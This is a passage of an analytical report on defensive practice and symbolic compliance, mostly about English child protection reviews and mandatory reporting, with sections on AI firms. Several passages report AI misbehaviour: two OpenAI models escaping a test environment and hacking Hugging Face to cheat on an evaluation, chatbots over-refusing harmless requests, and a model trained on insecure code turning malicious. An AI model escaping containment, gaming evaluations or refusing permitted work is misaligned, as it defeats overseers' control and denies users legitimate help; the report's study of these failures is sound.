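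OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests, backed by the judgment of its internal safety advisers. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the original wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled the meaning before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

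The complaint does not establish that OpenAI complied only symbolically. The company ran tests, activated some safeguards and gave a reason for leaving out others. Either OpenAI broke a meaningful rule, as the Midas Project alleged, or the rule demanded less than many readers had thought. But OpenAI used the same document to interpret the rule and to report that it had followed it. The public argument was also largely about what a sentence meant, and much less about whether this model needed the missing safeguards. If companies and their critics get used to arguing this way, staff may start to write frameworks with the next complaint in mind.

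#### The Hugging Face breach and the Astra pause

A more serious test followed in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The two models were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. The founder of the Midas Project and a lawyer at Encode both told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have reached "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions.

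Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the breach. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill a year earlier, asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that an executive at a smaller AI company suggested the new rules might protect OpenAI from competitors that could not afford to comply, but might also be needed.

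That same month, OpenAI found that a model it was developing, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for carrying out cyberattacks. It paused some internal work on the model until it had better security, which suggests that its rule for such models was more than symbolic. The company said its stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Still, the pause came weeks after an embarrassing breach, so the threshold may not have been the only reason for it. In July, OpenAI had also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and given its work to staff in other teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The company has not said who made the decision about Astra.

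For developers, this evidence points most clearly to too few rules. The frameworks contain few commitments that an outsider could enforce, and the main state law missed the most alarming incident of its first year. The evidence that the paperwork is empty is weaker, because the best-documented failures are a missing model card and a disputed omission, and both came to light when outsiders compared what a company did with what it had said. There is very little evidence of too much paperwork, perhaps because nobody has watched the staff at work, as researchers did in the English councils, and a published system card does not show how many hours people spent writing it or what they would otherwise have done.

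### Hiring software in New York City

Deployers have had longer to respond to New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. The law covers employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the previous year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

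The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 50% of men, women have an "impact ratio" of 30 divided by 50, or 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes an early check on the law, in which 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These low counts do not prove that most of the employers were breaking the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may have decided that it is exempt, or may not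 use such a tool at all.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right department.

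An audit that nobody has to act on can easily become symbolic compliance, and some of the 18 published reports may have been just that. But most employers in the study had not published a report at all. The larger problem was that the law had a narrow scope, employers decided for themselves whether it covered them, and the city department rarely checked. English councils had the opposite problem, because they could not decide that the child protection guidance did not apply to them, and inspectors checked their files.

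### AI note-taking in social work

Social work departments also deploy AI, and many British councils have bought AI tools to reduce the paperwork that Munro described. A typical tool records a social worker's conversation with a family, transcribes it and drafts a case note or an assessment. The social worker is supposed to correct the draft before it goes on the file, and this check is the main safeguard against errors.

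For *Scribe and Prejudice?* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 39 social workers at 17 councils in England and Scotland. Many said the AI tools saved time and let them give people their full attention during a visit instead of taking notes. Some had also found serious mistakes. In one case, the AI had wrongly indicated that a person had suicidal thoughts. The time social workers spent checking the AI's output ranged from a few minutes to an hour.

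The interviews with 39 people support the view that social workers had too much paperwork and that AI can reduce it. They also suggest how AI drafting could produce empty paperwork, because a social worker with a full caseload has a strong incentive to skim a draft that reads well. A mistake about suicide could then stay in someone's records from one assessment to the next. A social worker who no longer writes the assessment may also lose a chance to notice that the argument for removing a child is weak. The interviews cannot show how often mistakes get past the social worker's check, and researchers would have to compare recordings with the final records to find out.

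Incomplete assessments may also become harder to spot. When busy staff skipped the middle of the old assessment form, a manager could at least see the gaps. An AI tool can fill every box after a single conversation with the parents, so the manager would have to ask the social worker or play the recording to find out whether anyone had listened to the child.

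## How fear of blame changes decisions

Deadlines gave English social workers a reason to close cases quickly, but fear of blame usually pushes them the other way. A social worker who closes a case takes a personal risk, because if the child later dies, people will want to know who closed it. Opening an unnecessary section 47 enquiry frightens the family for a few weeks and takes up some of the team's time, but it carries hardly any personal risk for the social worker, because nobody holds an inquiry into an investigation that found nothing.

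Someone who will suffer for only one kind of mistake has good reason to avoid it, even when doing so seriously harms other people. A social worker who fears blame can pass the decision up to a manager, refer the family to another agency, or record every phone call in detail. Each of these is sometimes the right thing to do. Whether it is defensive depends on the worker's reasons, and defensive practice is hard to detect from outside because workers seldom record that they acted to protect themselves.

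In a survey published in 2005 by David Studdert and colleagues, 93% of 824 Pennsylvania specialists at high risk of being sued said they practised defensive medicine. Most ordered extra tests or referred patients to other doctors, but 42% had also cut back their practice, for example by avoiding patients with complicated problems. The survey was done during a political fight over malpractice insurance, which gave doctors a reason to exaggerate. Still, it suggests that fear of blame can lead doctors to do too much for some patients and to turn others away.

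### A worked example

Suppose a council receives 10,000 referrals in a year, and 100 of the children are in serious danger. At first its social workers investigate only when the signs are fairly strong. Their investigations cover 70 of the 100 children in danger and 5% of the other 9,900. After a scandal, the same number of staff investigate on weaker signs, and their investigations cover 90 of the 100 and 20% of the others.

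| | Before the scandal | After the scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Children in danger whom staff investigate | 70 | 90 |
| Other children whom staff investigate | 495 | 1,980 |
| Total investigations | 565 | 2,070 |
| Investigations that concern a child in danger | 12.4% | 4.3% |
| Hours available for each investigation | 20 | 5.5 |

The lower threshold leads to investigations of 20 more children who are in danger and 1,485 more who are not, or about 74 false alarms for each additional child in danger. The ratio is this high because so few of the referred children are in danger that even a modest error rate among the other 9,900 produces many investigations.

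Investigating more children can also mean protecting fewer, because social workers have less time for each case. If social workers with 20 hours per case recognised the danger nine times out of ten, they would protect 63 of the 70 children before the scandal. To protect as many afterwards, with about a quarter of the time per case, they would have to recognise the danger in 70% of the 90 children. If they managed only 60%, they would protect 54, nine fewer than before.

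With about 19 extra full-time workers, the council could keep spending 20 hours on every case and would protect 81 children. A lower threshold can therefore be the right policy if the council pays for the extra workers and if the benefit to 18 more children justifies investigating 1,485 more families.

The choice is much simpler for a social worker with one doubtful case. About one in 75 of the extra cases involves a child in danger, so if she closes the case, she takes that chance of missing the child and having to answer for it. If she opens it, most of the hours it takes come from other children's cases, and nobody will trace what happens to those children back to her.

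### Peter Connelly and the rise in care applications

Professionals had seen Peter Connelly about 60 times in the eight months before he died in August 2007. Just over a week before his death, Haringey's lawyers advised that the council did not have enough grounds to apply for a care order. The public heard about him only in November 2008, when the trial over his death ended.

*The Sun* named officials it considered responsible and started a petition to have them dismissed, which more than a million people signed. Ed Balls, the minister for children's services, ordered an urgent inspection of Haringey. On 1 December he received the inspectors' report and announced at a televised press conference that he was removing Sharon Shoesmith, the council's director of children's services. A week later Haringey dismissed her without compensation. It later dismissed the social worker and her manager.

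In May 2011 the Court of Appeal ruled that Balls and Haringey had acted unlawfully, because neither had given Shoesmith a fair chance to answer the criticisms. The judges said that accountability does not mean "heads must roll". They did not decide whether she had run the service well. By then, directors and social workers elsewhere had known for two and a half years what could happen to them after a child died.

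*Re-envisaging professional curiosity and challenge* (Dickens, Cook and colleagues, 2023) describes the bind this puts staff in. The law allows the state to force its way into family life only as a last resort, but when children are harmed in England, there is "extreme anger and blame towards child welfare professionals". Politicians added to the pressure. When Michael Gove commissioned the Munro Review in 2010, he used his letter to ask for social workers with the confidence to challenge parents. Dickens and colleagues point out that he did this before the review had drawn any conclusions.

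Councils in England made about 6,500 applications for care orders in 2008–09 and about 8,800 in 2009–10, a rise of 36%, according to Cafcass. By 2016–17 there were more than 14,000. The initial rise followed the publicity in late 2008, about 15 months after Peter Connelly died, so it was probably more a response to the outcry than to the death itself. Part of it may also have been a rebound, because applications had dipped for a while after the government changed the procedure for care cases in spring 2008 and raised the court fee for a fully contested case from £150 to £4,825.

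More applications could also mean that councils were protecting children they had previously left at home. Cafcass asked its guardians, who represent children in court, about samples of the new cases. They thought most of the applications were justified and some should have come sooner. Research supports their view. In 2011, Jim Wade and colleagues found that maltreated children who stayed in care generally did better than those who returned to their parents. Victoria Climbié and Peter Connelly both died after agencies had intervened too little.

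A social worker who applies to court out of fear may therefore still be right about the child. The guardians' answers are better evidence about the children than about the social workers' motives. They also cover only families who reached court, where a judge can turn down a weak case. Judges do not review enquiries that end without a court application.

### The rise in section 47 enquiries

English councils opened 72,100 section 47 enquiries in the year to March 2004 and 201,200 in the year to March 2019, while the number of children grew by less than a tenth. Referrals do not explain much of the rise either. Councils opened roughly one enquiry for every seven referrals in 2009–10 and more than one for every three in 2024–25.

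Fear of blame would produce this pattern, particularly as a falling share of enquiries has led to a child protection conference. But other things were changing as well:

- Parliament widened the legal definition of harm. Since 2005 it has included the harm a child suffers from seeing or hearing someone else being ill-treated, which brought in many more cases of domestic violence.
- Scandals in Rochdale, Rotherham and other towns showed that agencies had ignored the sexual exploitation of teenagers by adults outside their families. Councils began to investigate such cases as child protection.
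- Councils cut the services that help families early. Pro Bono Economics, a charity that analyses data for other charities, calculated that spending on them fell by almost half between 2010–11 and 2019–20. Some families probably got no help until their problems were bad enough for an enquiry.

The first two changes were deliberate decisions to protect more children. Nobody has worked out how much of the rise each cause explains, and the national statistics don't record why a manager opened an enquiry. The numbers also kept rising after the Munro Review recommended fewer rules and more judgment, which suggests that fewer rules alone do not make people less afraid.

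### Mandatory reporting in Pennsylvania and Western Australia

American states have written the same incentive into law. Every state requires certain professionals to report suspected child abuse. Failing to report can be a crime, but the law protects people who report in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

Pennsylvania went further after the 2012 conviction of Jerry Sandusky, a university football coach who had abused boys for years while people around him failed to report what they knew. New laws, most of which took effect at the end of 2014, required more people to report, increased the penalties for failing to do so, and counted less severe injuries as abuse.

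NBC News and ProPublica examined the results in 2022. In the five years after the change, people reported nearly 200,000 children as possible victims, 72% more than in the previous five years. Investigators dismissed the allegations for about nine in ten of these children. They identified some 6,000 more children who might have been harmed than in the earlier period. That is roughly one in 14 of the 84,000 or so additional children reported, and some of the 6,000 would not have counted as abused under the old definition. The journalists found no proof that the laws had prevented the most serious cases.

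Western Australia had better results. In 2009 it began to require doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police officers to report suspected sexual abuse. Ben Mathews and colleagues found that reports from these professions rose from an average of 662 a year before the change to 2,448 after it, and the cases that investigators confirmed rose from 160 to 327. The share of reports that led to a confirmed case fell from 24% to 13%, but the state was finding twice as many sexually abused children.

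At first the Western Australian investigators could not keep up and looked into a smaller share of the reports, but the share recovered within a few years. The law was also narrower than Pennsylvania's, because it covered one kind of abuse and a few professions whose members could learn what to look for. False alarms multiplied in both places, as in the worked example, but Western Australia got much more in return.

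### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attacker

Much like a teacher in Pennsylvania, an AI company that reports a user to the police passes on a suspicion for somebody else to investigate. It therefore has less reason to hold back than a council, which uses up its own staff when it opens too many enquiries.

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and a teacher at a school, before killing herself. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. After human review, the company banned her for breaking its rules but did not tell the police, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported.

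*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's standard for calling the police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company decided that the account did not meet this standard. About a dozen employees had looked at the conversations, and some wanted to contact the police, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson, the law firm representing the victims, drew on an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*.

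The decision looks plainly wrong now, but the reviewers did not know what would happen. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026). Suppose that one user in a million was planning to kill someone. A system that caught all 800 and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand other users would flag about 800,000 people by mistake. OpenAI has not made public its real error rates or how many similar accounts its reviewers saw that summer whose owners never hurt anyone.

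OpenAI also had reason to fear blame for reporting too much. Later in the summer of 2025, the company disclosed that it might pass threatening conversations to the police, which made many users furious (Al-Sibai, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*). Some staff wanted to alert the authorities more often than the usual 15 to 30 times a year, while the legal team argued for users' privacy, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a short summary of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*.

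The shooting made it far riskier for OpenAI not to refer an account. Ministers summoned its executives to Ottawa, and two days later its vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote to the Canadian government that the company would refer the same account if it found it today. Its more flexible criteria no longer required a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts helped to assess difficult cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) repeated these criteria in April. But O'Leary wrote that the company had brought in the experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria, so at least some of the change probably came before the shooting.

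In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement. At the old rate, it would have made four to eight. The two figures may not count the same things, and the company has not published figures for the quarters in between. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI also did not say how many of the referrals led to arrests or which countries they went to.

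Some referrals seem to have helped. A man in Florida gave ChatGPT a detailed plan to murder his ex-girlfriend, and police arrested him after OpenAI alerted the FBI, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026). The result was less clear in Brazil, where police arrested a farmer they accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. A court released him after 54 days in custody because the investigation had been delayed, according to Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*. His release therefore does not show that the alarm was false. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

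OpenAI linked to a report on the Brazilian case when it announced the 200 referrals and claimed they were disrupting violent plots. But the man left custody on 13 August, so police must have arrested him around 20 June, before the quarter began.

In 30 complaints filed in September, survivors of the shooting made a more serious allegation, that OpenAI's safety team had recommended telling the Canadian police and the department responsible for public relations had overruled it. Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations played any part in such decisions. Kwon also said it was "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, who leads that department, had been involved in the original referral decision. No court has decided who is right. If the allegation is true, the company was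 practising defensively when it stayed silent, because it was more worried about the publicity from a referral than about the people at risk.

British Columbia's government has also sued. Its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

The increase in referrals might be defensive, or OpenAI might have corrected a threshold that was too high. Knowing what share of referrals the police considered credible, and how that share changed as the total rose, would help distinguish the two. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including these figures. Geist argues that the public needs more transparency from AI companies rather than more reports to the police. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations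 team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems were the ones making money from them.

### Reports of child abuse material

American companies have much less choice about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires them to report any apparent abuse images they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearing house that forwards the reports to the police. Since 2024 a large company that knowingly fails to report has faced a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence. There is no fine for sending too many reports or unusable ones.

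OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports between January and June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or piece of content, so the total is not a count of offenders or images. It is still far larger than the company's 200 referrals for violence. Software can match a picture against a database of known abuse images, but no such database exists for violent intent, so more of the decisions about violence depend on judgment.

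Amazon's reports fit the theory of defensive practice more closely. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, the vast majority from Amazon, which had found the material in data it was gathering to train AI models. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting system, said the police could not act on Amazon's reports because the company had not given details of where the material came from. Amazon said it would rather report too much than miss a case.

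Amazon's scanning was still useful because it kept the material out of the training data. The law also required the company to report what it found, so the number of reports was only partly its choice. But a report that doesn't say where the material came from does almost nothing to help a child, though it protects the company from a fine.

Useless reports also take time from useful ones. In 2024 Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford University studied NCMEC's system and found that police forces could not keep up. Officers often could not tell from a report whether it would lead to someone abusing a child or someone who had shared an old image as a sick joke. This is the same problem as having 5.5 hours for an investigation that needs 20.

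False alarms can also hurt the people who are wrongly reported. *The New York Times* reported in 2022 that a father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures. Google's software flagged the photographs, and the company reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account. Restoring it would have carried a small risk for Google if the police were wrong, while refusing meant losing one customer.

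### Chatbots that refuse or redirect

A chatbot can also give an answer that protects the company more than it helps the user. For example, a user might describe a painful argument with a sister and ask how to apologise, and the chatbot might recommend a therapist. That answer carries little legal risk for the company, but it does little to help the user apologise.

Anthropic warned against this in its January 2026 constitution, which describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. Its example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where that does not serve the person. Anthropic worries that a model trained on such a rule might learn that it cares more about "covering myself" than about the person it is talking to, and might apply that lesson to situations that have nothing to do with emotions.

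This is a hypothesis about training, and Anthropic did not offer an experiment to prove it, but related evidence makes it plausible. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user and found that it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

AI models have refused harmless requests. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions that resembled dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, completely refused 38% of them. GPT-4 refused far fewer, so companies could already avoid many of these refusals. The test cannot show whether the refusals came from fear of blame, and they may have come from crude training instead. Unlike English councils, companies also have a strong commercial reason not to annoy their users.

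But lawsuits now put pressure on AI companies to restrict what their chatbots say. Before the September complaints, Bond counted more than 30 cases against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users, most of them about ChatGPT. In October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers obtained them. The limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even if the information is available elsewhere online, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

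OpenAI has a reasonable argument for a blanket limit, because ChatGPT cannot check whether a user who claims to be a historian is telling the truth, and a few attackers do study earlier attacks. But the limit also applies to teachers, journalists and people trying to prevent the next shooting, who are unlikely to sue OpenAI over an answer that was too short.

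## How reviews of child deaths moved from blame to systems analysis

After a child's death, staff who fear blame have good reason to say as little as possible, which makes it hard to find out why they acted as they did. English agencies held serious case reviews for three decades, and for most of that time reviewers were better at establishing what had happened than at explaining it. In 2008 three researchers proposed a different method, adapted from accident investigation in aviation, engineering and health care.

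### The old serious case review

A committee of senior people from the council, the police, the health service and other local agencies decided when to hold a serious case review. From the mid-2000s it was called the local safeguarding children board. Each agency examined its own work on the case, and an independent author combined the results in an overview report. The author therefore got much of the material from the agencies under review. In Haringey, Sharon Shoesmith ran the council's children's services and chaired the board responsible for the first review of Peter Connelly's death.

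The government introduced these reviews in July 1988 and gave them five tasks, which Dickens and colleagues list in their history of the system. Reviewers had to establish the facts, judge whether staff had acted reasonably, check whether they had followed procedures, consider whether the services had matched the family's needs, and recommend any action. The government expected each review to take two or three weeks.

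In 1999, new government guidance required reviewers to identify what local agencies could learn about working together, how they would act on it and what would change as a result. Reviews were meant to be a learning process rather than an ordeal. They were to make a few specific recommendations, and carrying these out was to take at least as much effort as the review. But the government kept no central record of the reviews or their findings, so researchers preparing the first national overview struggled even to count the reviews.

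The change of aims did little for the staff. Researchers who interviewed some of the staff involved in reviews from 2005–07 found that none was satisfied with their role in the process, and most felt left out. The reports were often more than 100 pages long, with detailed chronologies and little explanation. A typical chronology might record that a social worker cancelled a visit in March, that a hospital letter went to the wrong office in April, and that both broke local procedure. An accurate record of this kind could still fail to help the next social worker, who would have the same caseload and the same reasons to cancel.

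In 2014 a national panel that advised on the reviews was still making this complaint. The panel, which included the head of the government's air accident investigators, thought reviewers were unlikely to find the root causes of a decision if they ignored "fear, exhaustion, overwork, timidity, wilful blindness and over-optimism". Dickens and colleagues noticed that reviewers criticised social workers for lacking curiosity and losing sight of the child, then showed the same faults in their own reports, which didn't ask why things had happened or describe what the child's life was like.

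### Ofsted's grades and the two Connelly reviews

Ofsted took over the inspection of children's services in April 2007 and also began grading serious case reviews. Its inspectors assessed how well each review had identified the lessons and the action needed, and were not supposed to grade the original work with the family. In the first year they judged 14 of 41 reviews inadequate and none outstanding.

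Ofsted found the first review of Peter Connelly's death inadequate. Ed Balls, the minister who removed Shoesmith, also directed Haringey's board to commission a second review. Local boards could now see that their own reviews might fail an inspection in the middle of a national scandal.

In 2010–11 Ofsted rated six of 117 reviews inadequate and five outstanding. The share rated inadequate had fallen from 34% to 5% in three years, and Ofsted described "a continually improving picture". Some of this improvement was probably real, because Ofsted gave low grades mainly for serious faults, such as vague terms of reference or an author who accepted the agencies' accounts without challenging them.

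But boards could also have learned what inspectors wanted to read. When Laming wrote his 2009 progress report, board members told him that Ofsted seemed to care more about the quality of the written report than about whether anyone learned from it. The number of recommendations supports their complaint. Reviews from 2009–11 made an average of 47 recommendations, more than any board could easily carry out, yet grades were best in those years. Ofsted stopped grading reviews after Munro recommended ending the practice.

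### How hindsight makes a death look predictable

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a little-known war between British and Gurkha forces in Nepal and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some of them which outcome had occurred, and they rated it as more likely than the other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts in the passage they thought mattered.

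Like Fischhoff's informed readers, anyone writing a serious case review already knows the outcome. *Learning together to safeguard children* (2009), a short summary of the new method from the Social Care Institute for Excellence, says that hindsight leads people to "grossly overestimate" how obvious the right decision looked and how easy it would have been to take. If the right decision looks that obvious, readers conclude that the worker who missed it must have been stupid, lazy or malicious. Air accident investigators were less likely to make this inference, because a pilot who flies into a mountain also dies, so few people would blame laziness.

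Figures from the reviews show how strong the effect can be. An overview of cases from 2009–11 found that 86% involved domestic violence, a parent's mental illness or a parent's drug or alcohol misuse. Someone reading the case files afterwards could easily see these problems as warnings that staff had missed. If the same share applied to all 178 reviews from that period, about 153 cases would have involved them. Councils received roughly 1.2 million referrals in those two years. Even if only one referral in ten involved any of these problems, social workers would have seen nearly 800 such referrals for each of those 153 cases.

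The legal test for removing a child also means that social workers will always leave some children in homes with a degree of risk. Dickens and colleagues argue that by repeating the same criticisms, the reviews had created an illusion that the work was simple and deaths were predictable. They cite Laming's 2009 report, in which he told the agencies "NOW JUST DO IT" (capitals in the original), as an example of the resulting frustration.

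Knowing the outcome is still useful to a reviewer, because it proves that the danger was real and shows which decisions mattered. But the reviewer can't learn from it how those decisions looked at the time, which only the people who made them know.

### The Learning Together method

The Social Care Institute for Excellence, a charity that advises on good practice, spent two years adapting systems analysis to child protection and tried it on two cases with local boards in England. The resulting guide was *Learning together to safeguard children* (Fish, Munro and Bairstow, 2008). Eileen Munro, who co-wrote it, began her review for the government two years later.

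The 2009 summary includes a case that shows how the method works. Doctors found that a baby boy with feeding problems had a fractured skull and a bruised chest, and his mother could not explain the injuries. The council placed him with foster carers. A new social worker took over, did not look further into how he had been hurt, and agreed to let him go home as long as his mother's partner lived elsewhere. A month later the baby had another skull fracture.

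#### Setting up the review

Fish and colleagues recommend a team of reviewers, because the work is too much for one person and team members can challenge each other's interpretations. In the pilots, it seemed to help that the reviewers came from outside the agencies involved. The team first meets the staff to explain the method. This meeting should include the staff's managers, since supervision, budgets and targets helped shape the decisions under review.

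A board could also choose a case that did not involve a death, such as one where a family had not changed in years, or one where everyone thought the work had gone well and wanted to know whether that was luck.

#### Conversations with staff

Two reviewers talk to each person alone for up to an hour and a half. Fish and colleagues call this a conversation to avoid the feel of a legal interview. One reviewer asks questions and the other listens and takes notes. The same pair should see everybody, so that they notice where accounts differ and can ask about it at once.

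The member of staff first tells the story in their own way. The reviewers then ask which moments changed the course of the case. For each one, they ask what caught the person's attention, what else the person was dealing with that day, what they hoped to achieve and what choices they thought they had. The reviewers also ask what went well and what small changes would help.

Memory is unreliable, particularly when people know how the case ended, so the reviewers compare each account with the written records. But the records are incomplete too. If the reviewers struggle to follow a file, that is evidence that the staff also found it hard to use.

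#### The view from inside the case

These conversations are meant to reconstruct how the situation looked to a particular person at the time, which Fish and colleagues call "local rationality". Fish and colleagues assume that an action that later turned out to be wrong usually seemed sensible to the person who took it.

In the baby's case, the new social worker's first contact was a telephone call from a police officer, who passed on the mother's suggestion that two teenage babysitters might have let the baby fall out of his buggy and been too frightened to admit it. The social worker therefore started with the idea that the injury was possibly an accident and that nobody in the family had caused it. Later evidence against this was less vivid, and she did not take it seriously enough. Her decision to send the baby home was still a mistake, but these events make it understandable.

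Other people in the same case will have seen it differently. A normal chronology hides these differences by merging all the views into one story, so the reviewers write an account that keeps them separate and shows where each came from.

#### Key episodes and contributory factors

The team then selects the "key practice episodes", the parts of the case that most affected how it developed. An episode might be a single telephone call or several months of inaction. The reviewers describe each one in a table with three columns: what happened and why it mattered, how good the work was, and why it made sense at the time. They divide an episode into smaller parts if only some of the work was good.

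Fish and colleagues acknowledge that this stage depends on hindsight, because reviewers need to know how the case ended to decide which episodes mattered. As a safeguard, reviewers record that judgment and the explanation in separate columns.

The last column lists the contributory factors. Some are close to the case, such as a hostile parent, a tired worker, a heavy caseload or a poor relationship with the local hospital. Others come from how senior managers allocate money and set priorities, or from government guidance, targets and software. One factor in the baby's case was that the supervisor relied on the social worker's account, which was quicker than reading the file, and so heard only the evidence that fitted the social worker's view.

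#### Patterns that recur in other cases

A review that stopped here would explain one case. Fish and colleagues want reviewers to use it as a "window" on the whole system and look for patterns likely to affect other families too. They group these patterns under six headings:

- how staff and their tools, such as forms and databases, affect each other
- how management, including targets and supervision, affects the work
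- how agencies work together in a crisis
- how agencies work together on assessments and long-term cases
- how families and professionals affect each other
- how people reason, including common errors such as sticking to a first impression

One of the pilot reviews gave a good example of a tool changing how people work. Social workers had presented assessments as finished and definitive, and other agencies had accepted them. The reviewers traced this partly to the official sequence for managing a case, which was to assess, plan, carry out the plan and then review it. "Assessment" had its own box near the start, so going back to it felt like an interruption. Staff had also come to treat a review as a check that they had carried out the plan, when they should have been asking whether the plan was still right.

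Reviewers cannot pursue every pattern, so they choose those that seem most widespread and most important for the future, which is a subjective judgement. Fish and colleagues cite a study which found that more senior safety specialists were more likely to focus on front-line problems than on those from higher up. To guard against this, staff involved in the case see three successive drafts and meet to discuss them.

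#### Recommendations

Fish and colleagues separate problems with a clear local answer from those that involve a trade-off or need more research. For example, a board can decide when one agency should copy another into a letter, and the exact rule matters less than everyone following it. More thorough supervision would take time away from other work, so the reviewers should describe the problem and leave senior managers to decide what to give up. If an assessment form does not capture risk well, somebody needs to research what should replace it, perhaps at national level.

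They warned that this makes it impossible for every recommendation to be "SMART", a common management acronym for specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and timely.

The guide was a first version, and the reviewers did not manage to involve parents and children in the pilots as they had intended. The two pilots showed that staff were willing to take part and found it useful, but could not show that any child was safer afterwards.

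### Why this is not a "no blame" approach

Investigators can ask why an action made sense without excusing it, although people often assume otherwise. A heading in the 2009 summary reads "This is not a 'no blame' approach", and the summary's anonymous account of the baby's case still calls the social worker's decision an error of judgment and says the explanation does not excuse it.

Fish and colleagues prefer the phrase "an open and fair culture", which they take from the patient safety researcher Charles Vincent. They argue it is often unfair to hold one person fully responsible for a bad outcome that had several causes, most of them outside that person's control. They admit it is hard to decide how much responsibility somebody has within a faulty system. But reviewers can still identify a worker who meant to cause harm or did not care whether it happened.

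The letter they drafted for staff was more reassuring. In it, they wrote that the local board had promoted the "no blame" premise of the work and that the agencies had raised the threshold for disciplinary action to serious malpractice. Without such a promise, few people would talk frankly about their mistakes. But a local board could make that promise only for its own agencies, and had no control over what a professional regulator, a court or a newspaper might do with the same facts.

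### "Information was not shared"

One of the most common findings in serious case reviews is that agencies did not share information. Suppose a health visitor learns that a mother's violent former partner has moved back in, and does not tell the family's social worker. The partner later injures the child. A traditional review would record that the health visitor failed to share information and recommend that the agency remind staff of their duty to do so, probably with a training course.

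That recommendation would work if the health visitor didn't know about the duty. Dickens and colleagues list eight other reasons why someone might not pass information on, and each would call for a different response in her case.

| Why the health visitor might not have told the social worker | What might need to change |
|---|---|
| She was very busy and knew that the social worker was too | Caseloads, or time set aside for such calls |
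| She had tried before, and the response put her off | How the council's team treats callers from other agencies |
| She did not know whom to tell | An up-to-date contact for each family |
| She was not sure that the news was significant | Regular discussions in which each profession explains what it needs to know |
| She was afraid of losing the mother's trust before she was certain | Supervision on how to raise the subject with the mother |
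| She feared blame for breaching the family's privacy | Clear legal advice, and managers who support staff who share in good faith |
| The computer system was confusing or not working | The software |
| She knew that no service was available to help | Funding for services, which may be a national decision |

A training course would do little about most of these. The board could provide an up-to-date contact within days, but lower caseloads would cost money, and the board might have no power over the software. If the reviewers found that several health visitors had stopped ringing because nobody at the council called them back, they would have found a pattern that was putting other children at risk.

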